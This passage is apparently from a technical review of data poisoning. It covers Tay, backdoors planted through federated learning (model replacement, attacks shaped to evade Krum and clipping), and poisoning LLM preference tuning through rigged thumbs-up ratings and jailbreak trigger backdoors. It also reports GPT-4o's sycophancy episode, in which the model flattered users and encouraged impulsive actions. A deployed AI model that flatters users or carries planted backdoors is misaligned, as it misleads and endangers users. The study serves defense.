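Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a less clear case of poisoning. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and suspended it the next day because it was posting racist messages. Walker (2016) reported that part of the problem was a "repeat after me" command that let users make Tay post whatever they liked. The command didn't require any learning, but Microsoft had also designed Tay to learn from its conversations.

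Some evidence suggests that Tay did more than repeat users' words. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts of its own. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* gives an example: when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay wasn't repeating the question, but users may not have taught it the answer, because Microsoft had built the chatbot partly from public data. PromptRiskDB reproduces a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. The case study concludes that users skewed Tay's data through the repeat command and that Tay then used the same language unprompted. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which doesn't settle whether Tay learned from them. It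 remains unclear how much of its output Tay learned from users, so the case is much weaker evidence of poisoning than the SpamBayes experiments.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a safety classifier retrained on newly reported attacks can be poisoned through about 1% of its training data.

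## Training shared across users' devices

In federated learning, users' devices do part of the training. This gives outsiders a more direct way to influence a model than spammers have, since spammers can influence a filter only through the mail they send. Each device trains the model on its owner's data and sends back the resulting change in the weights, but not the data itself. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for Siri's speech recognition (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021, *Back to the Drawing Board*).

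Training a model across users' devices lets developers learn from text and speech that people wouldn't want to upload. Unlike a spammer, a malicious participant can see the model's current weights whenever the server picks their device, but not anyone else's data.

### How the server combines updates

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks m participants, usually at random, and sends them the current weights, G.
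2. Each participant takes gradient steps on their own data and ends up with slightly different weights, L.
3. Each participant sends back an update, u = L − G.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the current weights:

G(new) = G + (1/m) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

This formula counts all participants equally, though many systems give more weight to participants with more data.

Suppose an attacker has trained a version of the model with a backdoor, X, and wants everyone to receive it. If they send the honest difference, X − G, the averaging shrinks it to 1/m of its size. So they multiply it by m before sending it. The new weights are then

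G(new) = X + (1/m) × (sum of the other updates)

Late in training, the honest updates point in different directions and mostly cancel out, so the result is close to X. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this attack model replacement.

Suppose ten participants are training a model in which one weight currently equals 2. Nine are honest and send changes of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.1. The tenth is an attacker who wants the weight to be 2.5. If the attacker sends 0.5, the average change is (0.1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.06, and the weight rises only to 2.06. If the attacker scales the change tenfold and sends 5, the average is (0.1 + 5)/10 = 0.51, and the new weight is 2.51.

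The simplest defense is norm clipping, which limits the length of each update. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If an update is longer than a limit S, the server multiplies it by S/‖u‖, which keeps its direction but cuts its length to S. The server then averages the ten updates, so no participant can move the model by more than S/10 in a round. With S = 0.6, the attacker's update of 5 is cut to 0.6 and moves the weight by 0.06, while the honest updates are unchanged.

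The limit applies to each participant in each round, so an attacker with three devices in the same round can move the model by 3S/10, and an attacker the server picks in several rounds can keep pushing the model in the same direction.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, and the server picked ten of them per round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label certain cars, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall, as birds. The trigger is part of the scene, so an unedited photo can set off this kind of backdoor.

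The second task was next-word prediction. The participants were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and the server picked 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a chosen word after a chosen phrase, for example to recommend a brand. The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks. In the image task, this was more than the number of participants per round because the server applied only a tenth of the average update.

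A single attacker could install a backdoor even if the server picked them only once. The backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined, and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. For images, the success rate was the share of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photos that the model labeled as birds. Backdoors installed late in training lasted longest, because honest users' updates were smaller by then. Even a weak backdoor in the word predictor worked for more than 20 rounds.

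Attackers with several devices had more chances to be picked for a training round. In the word task, an attacker with eight devices, or 0.01% of the total, achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. With 100 places per round, the server would pick one of the eight about once in those 100 rounds. Poisoning the participants' data without scaling the updates took far more devices for a similar effect. The number was 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) according to its results section.

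*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied an attack with a narrower goal. Ten participants trained a classifier on 60,000 pictures of clothing, all taking part in every round. One participant was malicious and wanted the model to label a particular sandal as a sneaker. It multiplied its update by ten, and after three rounds the model was highly confident in the wrong label but still did well on other pictures. Plain data poisoning failed completely, even with 1,000 mislabeled copies of the sandal.

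A server that inspected the updates could have detected this attack, because the malicious update on its own made the model much less accurate. So Bhagoji and colleagues had the attacker also train for ordinary accuracy and keep its update close to the average of the other participants' previous updates. This version passed an accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, and a refined version looked normal in both accuracy and distance from the other updates.

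The attacker can work out that average without seeing any individual update. They know the weights before and after a round, so they can subtract their own contribution from the change. Using the average to predict the others' next updates raised the model's confidence in the wrong label from 63% to 82% in the second round.

The two teams disagree about each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues say that model replacement works only once the model has nearly finished learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it works in any round, though better late in training. They also say that Bhagoji's attacker has to take part in every round or the model will forget the false label. A phone owner can't arrange to be picked for every round, so model replacement seems the more serious threat to systems with many users.

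### Rules that ignore outliers

Plain averaging is fragile because a single extreme value can move the result by any amount. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several proposed replacements. The last column shows how each affects the weight in the ten-person example, where the attacker sends 5.

| Rule | What the server does | New weight |
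|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all the updates | 2.51 |
| Norm clipping, S = 0.6 | Shortens long updates, then averages | 2.07 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value for each weight separately | 2.05 |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 2.05 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that is closest to its neighbors | 2.0 or 2.1 (a tie) |

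To use Krum, the server assumes a number of attackers, f. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the m − f − 2 nearest other updates (seven in the example, with f = 1). It applies the update with the lowest total and discards the rest.

All of these rules stop the crude attack, but an attacker who knows the rule can adapt to it, and Krum is easy to exploit. It favors updates that are close to many others, so the attacker trains a backdoored model that stays close to the current one. If Krum chooses that model's update, it doesn't average it with the others, so the backdoor isn't diluted. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment, Krum chose a single attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. In a simulated round with 1,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum would very probably choose an update from an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them.

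The median did little better against Bhagoji's attacker, who didn't scale the update. The model mislabeled the sandal with about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

Other attacks exploit the natural spread of honest updates. Zhang and colleagues describe A Little Is Enough, in which attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest changes to each weight, then shift their own values by a small multiple of the standard deviation. None of the values looks extreme, but they are all shifted in the same direction. The min-max attack moves the malicious update as far as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. To get around clipping, attackers can keep their updates within the limit and send them repeatedly, or choose a backdoor that honest training rarely disturbs.

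Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defenses and found that no single attack was best. On handwritten digits, the A Little Is Enough attack was among the most damaging. On CIFAR-10, the two simplest attacks, sending random noise and reversing the direction of the update, did more harm. A developer who tests a defense against only one sophisticated attack may therefore miss a simpler one that works better on their data.

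The rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking, because an unusual update may come from an honest person with unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor was right 19.3% of the time with plain averaging and only 16.2% with a median. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulation on CIFAR-10, plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2%, and Krum 46.9%. On this evidence, clipping is the most attractive of the rules, since it loses little accuracy and the server has to calculate only one length per update.

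### Hiding updates from the server

Keeping data on the phone doesn't fully protect it. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* that attackers can extract information about training data from a model's weights. Updates also reveal such information, so someone running the server could inspect them and learn something about what a user typed.

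Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the users' updates. In a common design, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs. Suppose Ana's update is 0.2, Ben's is 0.1, and their shared number is 7. Ana sends 7.2 and Ben sends −6.9. The server learns nothing from either number alone, but adding them gives 0.3, the sum of the original updates.

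Under secure aggregation, the server can read only the sum of the updates. That is enough to compute an average, but the server needs the individual updates to run Krum, take a median or check an update's length. If Ben sends an update a hundred times too large, the server can't tell that it came from him. It could ask every phone to clip its own update, but an attacker can skip that step. Testing the combined model doesn't solve the problem either, because a backdoored model does well on ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described building efficient anomaly detection into secure aggregation as a difficult open problem.

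Where developers use secure aggregation, the privacy of honest users also protects attackers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 platforms and simulators for federated learning in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. Of the nine from industry, only four offered secure aggregation. Chen and colleagues conclude that a realistic attacker wouldn't scale up an update, because the server might notice and scaling can damage the model's ordinary accuracy. But a server that can inspect updates may not do so. Only three of the 14 offered a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, and the comparison lists no protection against poisoning for the other 11.

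### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues think earlier papers exaggerated the danger. The best-known attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which has an interest in the conclusion but also knows how such systems run.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically control up to 0.1% of participants to poison the data on their phones, which doesn't require breaking into the software. Directly changing the updates that phones send does require this, so they lower the limit to 0.01%. For Gboard, that would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million for the hardware alone at their estimate of about $25 per phone. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes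 to the app. They point out that someone with that much control over people's phones could make more money by stealing their logins.

They then simulated attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, with 1,000 to 34,000 participants, of whom only 25 or 50 took part in each round. With clipping, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of participants were malicious. Capping how much data each participant could contribute was enough to make data poisoning nearly harmless.

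Shejwalkar and colleagues also call plain averaging highly robust, which is harder to accept. With 0.01% of participants sending malicious updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwriting, the paper gives a drop of 10 points in its introduction but about 2 in its results section. These figures compare the model's best accuracy in any round with and without the attack. The researchers acknowledge that, under plain averaging, one malicious update stops all further learning as soon as the server picks it. A developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint, but would have to notice the damage first.

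The two sides differ more in the attacker's goal they consider. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy, which have to outweigh the training from thousands of honest users. A backdoor affects a few inputs that honest users may never train on. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple mislabeling can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defenses, even though similar mislabeling has no effect on the overall accuracy of an unprotected system. Their reassuring results therefore provide little evidence about backdoors.

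A realistic share of attackers doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight devices made up 0.01% of participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Clipping seems to matter more than the share of attackers. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined clipping with random noise, the recipe for differential privacy (which a later section covers as a bound on influence), the attack needed at least 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. An attacker with 0.01% of all devices would have one device selected about every ten rounds. Settings strict enough to stop the attack entirely also made the model much less accurate.

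The results also depend on what data honest participants have. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, only the attacker had photos with the trigger. They report that the backdoor still works if others have similar photos, but the model forgets it sooner. An attacker will therefore do better with a rare trigger, although it will come up less often in use. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun gave honest participants correctly labeled examples of the inputs the attacker targeted. According to Zhang and colleagues, this work showed that clipping can effectively counter a backdoor without hurting overall performance.

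Chen and colleagues retested six backdoor attacks in 2026 under what they consider practical conditions. Of the 100 participants, 1% to 10% were malicious, and the server picked ten participants at random each round. Phones differed in data, speed and connection, and the attackers didn't scale their updates. Some earlier papers had let the attacker take part in several rounds in a row. If the server picks 10% of participants at random each round, the chance that it picks a given phone five rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

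The attacks became weaker and much less reliable, but some still worked. Chen and colleagues averaged each attack's success rate over the last tenth of training, because the rate in the final round can be a fluke. Several attacks kept a high success rate on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets. Most did poorly on tabular data, though one based on rare inputs remained effective on one of the two tabular datasets. Adding attackers didn't always make an attack more successful. One attack did well when attackers made up a particular share of participants, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed, which a developer would surely notice.

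These results came from a server that used plain averaging and no defense, so they probably overstate the risk to a system that clips updates. The share of attackers was also at least 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for attackers who control the updates. Researchers still don't agree on what "realistic" means. *XFED* (2026) reports that a successful attack on a real system typically requires about 20% of participants, and suggests that malware on people's devices is a more plausible way to reach that share than fake accounts. It proposes an attack in which the infected devices don't need to coordinate. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as effective but less realistic than a series of smaller poisoned updates.

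Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attacks on overall accuracy pose little threat in practice. I find this convincing for a keyboard with a billion users, provided the server enforces clipping. The evidence on backdoors is less settled because nobody has published a test on a live system of that size.

### Fine-tuning language models together

These arguments rely heavily on random selection from a huge crowd, which may not be available when a few organizations fine-tune a language model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such groups of up to 100 banks or hospitals, where everyone takes part in every round, so one malicious member out of ten makes up 10% of each round. They think a malicious member is unlikely because the members have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. This reasoning depends on the members' incentives and security, and the averaging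 itself offers little protection if it turns out to be wrong.

Participants usually fine-tune with LoRA. In the procedure described in *ProtegoFed* (2026), the server sends out LoRA's small set of added weights, the participants train them on their own instructions and answers, and the server averages the results. A malicious participant can change only the added weights, but these affect how the whole model behaves. According to *FedGraph* (2026), such a participant can choose the triggers, the share of poisoned examples, the training method and which updates to send. In October 2026, *FedGraph* still described the effect of backdoors on this kind of fine-tuning as underexplored.

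*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) concludes that federated fine-tuning is highly vulnerable to malicious participants and that traditional statistical defenses fail when participants train only a small set of weights. It also reports that malicious and honest LoRA updates form distinguishable patterns. Its defense, a classifier trained to detect and suppress malicious updates, improved robustness with several language models and different proportions of attackers.

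But developers have to retrain or adapt the classifier for each base model, and it may become less reliable as the shared model changes over many rounds. It also has to examine each participant's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. *ProtegoFed* looks for poison in the training data instead of the updates. The server never sees that data, so honest participants have to check it, and one participant's data may not be enough to recognize the poison.

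## Upvotes and downvotes on a chatbot's answers

A chatbot user has fewer ways to influence training than a participant in federated learning, since they can only write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers. But *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is enough to make a language model favor a false statement of the attacker's choosing. This was surprising because users can rate only what the model has written, so it seemed that nobody could reward a falsehood the model would never produce. Researchers also tended to describe preference tuning as shallow, changing a model's tone and style but not its factual knowledge. And many people assumed that the ratings of honest users would outweigh those of a few dishonest ones.

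### From a rating to a change in the weights

Hilel and colleagues mostly used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns directly from single ratings and doesn't need a reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt x, the model's answer y, and a rating f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The model in training gives the answer a probability π(y|x). A frozen copy, saved before training, gives it a probability π_ref(y|x). KTO compares the two:

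r(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This number starts at 0 and becomes positive if training makes the answer more likely. The loss is the average, over all the ratings, of

1 − σ(f × β × (r(x, y) − z₀(x)))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The setting β balances fitting the ratings against staying close to the frozen copy. The term z₀(x) measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have drifted overall from the frozen copy's. The loss falls as r rises above z₀ for an upvoted answer, and as r drops below z₀ for a downvoted one.

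Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. If y⁺ is the answer the user preferred and y⁻ is the other one, the loss is the average of

−log σ(β × (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

The DPO loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. DPO suits a service that asks users to compare two answers, while KTO suits one with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Neither loss depends on why the user wrote the prompt.

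### Why the attacker wants even odds

An attacker can upvote a false answer only after the model produces it. Hilel and colleagues therefore had the attacker supply one true and one false statement and ask the model to pick one at random. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it appears and can also downvote the true one. In their main example, the false statement is that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The attack succeeds if the model later favors this claim when other people ask ordinary questions about wags.

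Hilel and colleagues aim for a prompt that makes the model state the falsehood about half the time. If the attacker ordered the model to state it, the model would almost certainly do so, and an upvote could hardly make the falsehood more likely in response to that prompt. If the prompt rarely produced the falsehood, the attacker would rarely get to upvote it.

They don't calculate how much the odds matter, but a simplified case illustrates it. Suppose the model can give only two answers, a false one with probability p and a true one with probability 1 − p. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds θ = log(p/(1 − p)). The attacker upvotes every false answer and downvotes every true one.

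- With probability p, the model gives the false answer. The upvote pushes θ up by an amount proportional to 1 − p.
- With probability 1 − p, it gives the true answer. The downvote also pushes θ up, by an amount proportional to p.

The expected push from one rated answer is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This equals 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only 0.095 when p = 0.05, so a rating has about five times as much effect in the first case. An attacker who only upvotes gets half the effect at any value of p. The first step of KTO training gives the same result multiplied by β/4, because r and z₀ are still 0 for every answer. After that step, the formula is only a rough guide.

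The attacker doesn't need the model to give the false answer exactly 50% of the time. Hilel and colleagues found that Qwen, a 7-billion-weight model, gave the false answer 47% of the time when told to choose at random. Another, Zephyr, included it in 68% of its responses. In the simplified case, a 68% probability still gives 87% of the maximum push.

The effect also has to carry over from the attacker's odd prompt to other people's questions. To encourage this, Hilel and colleagues tried ending the prompt with an ordinary question about the subject.

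### How well the attack worked

In the main experiment, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it. They then gave the model pairs of statements, one true and one false, and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the false one. For invented animals, this rate rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attack prompt included the ordinary question. In a comparison run where the attacker could write the answers directly, the rate reached 97%.

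A model guessing at random would choose the false statement half the time, so a rate of 51% means the attack largely erased the model's preference for the truth without giving it much preference for the falsehood.

Hilel and colleagues also tried planting false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 stock index, and insecure code. The code switched off the check that a program is connected to the real website. They tested each kind of poison with pairs of statements and with open-ended questions. They used GPT-4o, another language model, to judge whether the answers to the open-ended questions showed the poison's influence.

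| What the attacker planted | Chose it in two-choice tests, before → after | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% → 51% or 65% | Little or none, except with thousands of poisoned ratings |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | Little or none, except with thousands of poisoned ratings |
| Insecure code | 0–3% → 53% | 60% of answers contained the flaw |

The open-ended results matter more, because people don't normally ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. For the invented animals and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers in open-ended tests with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, 16% of open-ended answers showed the effects of the poisoning. An attacker is unlikely to supply half the ratings for a popular chatbot.

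Insecure code was much easier to plant, and 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000 were enough. Hilel and colleagues suggest that making a model favor something it can already do is easier than overriding facts it has learned. Zephyr's training data presumably included plenty of code with this flaw, and such code runs normally. On this evidence, the attack threatens a model's habits more than its factual knowledge.

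The results with DPO were much weaker. With the same prompts and 10% poisoned pairs, Hilel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in two-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% on either reading. A single DPO setup doesn't show that the method is safer, but the result weakens their claim that preference tuning in general is vulnerable.

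There are other reasons these results may not apply to commercial chatbots. A script assigned the ratings, the models were small, and Zephyr was already prone to inventing financial news (the baseline was 34%). Companies may also have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge this and say they contacted major providers about the attack.

### Attackers who can write the answers

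Earlier attacks on preference data gave the attacker more control. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) let the attacker poison the preference data itself to plant a backdoor, so that adding a secret trigger word to any prompt made the model comply with harmful requests. They found this backdoor much harder to plant than earlier ones in language models, perhaps because it has to work for every harmful request rather than for one chosen output.

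Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (*Best-of-Venom*, 2024) studied an attacker who wants a model to mention something, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. The attacker adds pairs of answers to a public preference dataset, writing at least one answer in each pair and choosing which counts as better. This is a realistic risk for developers who download such datasets to save money. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two of these datasets, one of which was built from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit.

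The attack works in two stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a language model on the preferred answers and trains a reward model on the pairs, so both learn from the poisoned data. Then the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer trains the language model on the picked answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues repeated the second stage three times. In most experiments, a single round could double how often the model produced what the attacker wanted.

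They added poisoned pairs equal to 1% of one dataset and about 5% of the other. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions they wanted became more frequent with each round and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers after three rounds. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks that promoted something, the model mentioned it favorably in at least 95% of its top-ranked answers, even when it was irrelevant to the question, which a developer would surely notice. Negative mentions were harder to plant.

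Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can poison only the reward model will probably succeed only if the language model already produces the wanted mention more than about 5% of the time. A reward has no effect on answers that the model never gives. This finding supports the reasoning behind *LLM Hypnosis*, which avoids the limit by using the prompt to make the wanted answer common.

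Users of coding assistants have an intermediate level of control, because they can edit the suggested code and some developers train on the edited version. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) built a code-completion system that learns from such edits, using a small model with 350 million weights. They trained it on five successive batches of simulated feedback and poisoned the last one. The attacker's edits planted three backdoors, which made the system recommend an outdated encryption protocol, advertise a software library, or install a malicious library with a misspelled name.

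With nine poisoned samples in a batch of about 85,000, the three backdoors produced the attacker's code in 69%, 21% and 29% of completions when the trigger was present. With 0.1% of the batch poisoned, all three rates were about 94%.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the backdoors would last by poisoning only the first batch and then training on clean ones. With 0.01% poison, all three backdoors had disappeared after two clean batches. They conclude that backdoors can't survive continued training, but this contradicts their results with 1% poison, where the backdoors still worked 99%, 58% and 97% of the time after three clean batches. An attacker who keeps using the product can also plant the backdoors again. Poisoning the fifth batch with another 0.01% brought the three success rates back to 67%, 19% and 21%.

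### Does the count or the share matter?

Hilel and colleagues found that adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. They trained Zephyr with different numbers of poisoned and honest ratings, running each combination 240 times across four pieces of false financial news. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, the model chose the false news 85% of the time when there were 2,000 honest ratings and 73% of the time when there were 10,000.

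The current version of the paper makes a stronger claim, reporting the same 73% for a ratio of one poisoned rating to 100 clean ones, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000. The first version, posted in July 2025, clearly attributes the 73% to 1,000 poisoned ratings, so the newer ratio may be a mistake. Both versions report that adding clean ratings does little to stop the attack, and that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share.

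Hilel and colleagues suggest that this is because all the poisoned ratings push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones are about other subjects and so don't counteract them. That was true of their clean data but may not be true of a real chatbot. Many people ask about the S&P 500, and some would upvote correct answers or downvote false ones, whereas nobody else would ask about wags. The experiment probably exaggerates the risk for popular subjects, but it may be a fair guide for obscure ones, such as a small company or a little-known person. Rare words were also the easiest to poison in spam filters, for the same reason.

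Theory points the other way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite an analysis from 2025 which found that an attacker who adds preference pairs needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Theorists in this area usually assume that the attacker wants to control the model's behavior as a whole, which honest data on every subject will resist. Hilel and colleagues' attacker wants to change one answer. (A later section looks at the same question for text in pre-training data.)

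Yang and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the whole preference dataset and reverses some of its labels. This attacker is also gray-box, but is more like a dishonest contractor than a chatbot user. Their main result is that the attacker can calculate in advance the effect of reversing a label in DPO, at least for a simplified kind of model.

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the first answer in a pair being better. An honest label favoring that answer pushes the model toward it with a strength of 0.1, because the prediction is already close to the label. A reversed label pushes the model toward the other answer with a strength of 0.9, so reversing the label changes the push by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. At a probability of 50%, the two strengths are 0.5 and 0.5, so the change is also 1, as it is for any other probability.

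Yang and colleagues calculate the change in the gradient by multiplying this 1 by β and by the difference between the two answers' features, which are lists of numbers that describe each answer. In the simplified model, the features never change, so the attacker can choose labels whose effects add up to the change they want, without seeing the weights during training. In a real language model, the effect of each reversal depends on the current weights, so the attacker can't calculate it this way.

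The same reasoning gives defenders a lower limit on the number of reversals. Let g be the gradient of the clean data's loss at the model the attacker wants, which measures how hard the clean data pulls away from it. A single reversal can change the gradient by at most 2β, so a fully successful attack needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

reversals. If ‖g‖ = 1 and β = 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least five labels. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can work.

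Their experiments were small. In one, they reversed seven labels among 50 comparisons from the same Reddit dataset and defined the attacker's goal as the resulting model. Both of their algorithms identified all seven labels. The model trained on the altered data was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's goal. But the attack altered 14% of the labels, a far larger share than a single chatbot user could supply.

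### When honest ratings change a chatbot

Ratings can change a deployed model even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

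The update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, but that users' feedback can favor agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

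This is good evidence that ratings can affect how a widely used chatbot behaves, though OpenAI didn't publish a test that separates their effect from the effect of the other changes. The episode also shows a limit of relying on large numbers of users. Averaging their ratings tends to cancel out biases that differ from person to person, but if most people like flattery a little, that bias remains however many people take part.

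The change in ChatGPT was broad and came from a preference shared by a great many users, so the episode doesn't show that a small group could plant a specific falsehood in it.

### Defenses that researchers have measured

Methods that try to find poisoned feedback by examining its content have performed poorly in tests. Sun and colleagues tried three existing methods on a batch in which 1% of the samples were poisoned. Two checked for unusual patterns in the model's internal representation of each sample, and the third checked for words that seemed out of place. The first two flagged clean samples about as often as poisoned ones. The third found at most 55% of the inserted text but also flagged 46% of the clean text. Even without an attack, the methods would have discarded 35%, 2% and 46% of the clean data. Baumgärtner and colleagues also consider detection ineffective, because their poisoned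 answers closely resembled the originals.

A more promising defense is to keep the data for the reward model separate from the data for fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank answers from a poisoned language model. The reward model seldom chose answers with the attacker's message until most of the answers contained it. But this was only a simulation, since they didn't train the language model on the clean reward model's choices. The defense also requires a trusted source of preferences. A chatbot company could pay people to provide them and keep users' ratings out of the reward model, but it would then lose much of the valuable information in those ratings.

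Standard tests of a model's abilities don't reveal the attack, and, as with the focused attack on SpamBayes, the defender doesn't know what to test for. In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at about 60% after poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned reward models were as accurate as unpoisoned models on clean preferences.

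OpenAI's experience shows that this is a problem even when the change is broad. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The tests it ran generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn them was likely to do well. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it anyway.

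OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if the numbers looked good. It also proposed an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These steps should catch another flattering chatbot, but they are less likely to catch a false claim about a subject that no tester thinks to ask about. Insecure code may be easier to find, because a developer can ask the model for many kinds of programs and run a security scanner on the results without knowing which flaw an attacker has planted.

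### Defenses that remain proposals

None of these studies tested a limit on how many ratings each account can contribute. How much a limit would help depends heavily on whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned ratings or a certain share of all ratings. Suppose a company accepts five ratings per account in each round of training. If 200 poisoned ratings are enough however many other ratings there are, the attacker needs only 40 accounts, so the limit would barely hinder them. If the attacker instead needs 10% of 10 million ratings, they need 200,000 accounts, which would be a serious obstacle.

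Sun and colleagues estimate that, for coding assistants, a poison share of 0.01% requires about 10 malicious accounts for every 100,000 users who share their data, if each malicious account provides as much feedback as an honest one. Accounts on free services cost almost nothing. A paid account might cost $100 a year, and the attacker could resell it afterward.

A company could also look for accounts that act together. Sun and colleagues suggest excluding feedback from suspicious users, or training a detector on feedback from verified accounts to flag feedback that looks different. They didn't test either idea, and they expect attackers could get around both by buying or sharing ordinary accounts. Coordinated accounts can also be hard to distinguish from honest ones, since thousands of honest people may ask about the same news story on the same day. A company that updates its model every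 few hours, as Cursor does, has less time to tell them apart.

A more obvious weakness of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* is its strange prompts, which contain the answer the attacker wants to reward. A company could discard ratings when the answer largely repeats text from the prompt. This would probably stop the attack as published, with modest drawbacks. It would also remove some honest ratings, for example when someone asks a chatbot to choose between two headlines or correct a sentence. Hilel and colleagues call for better ways to clean up feedback data but don't test any, so it isn't known how well such a filter would work against an attacker who expects it.

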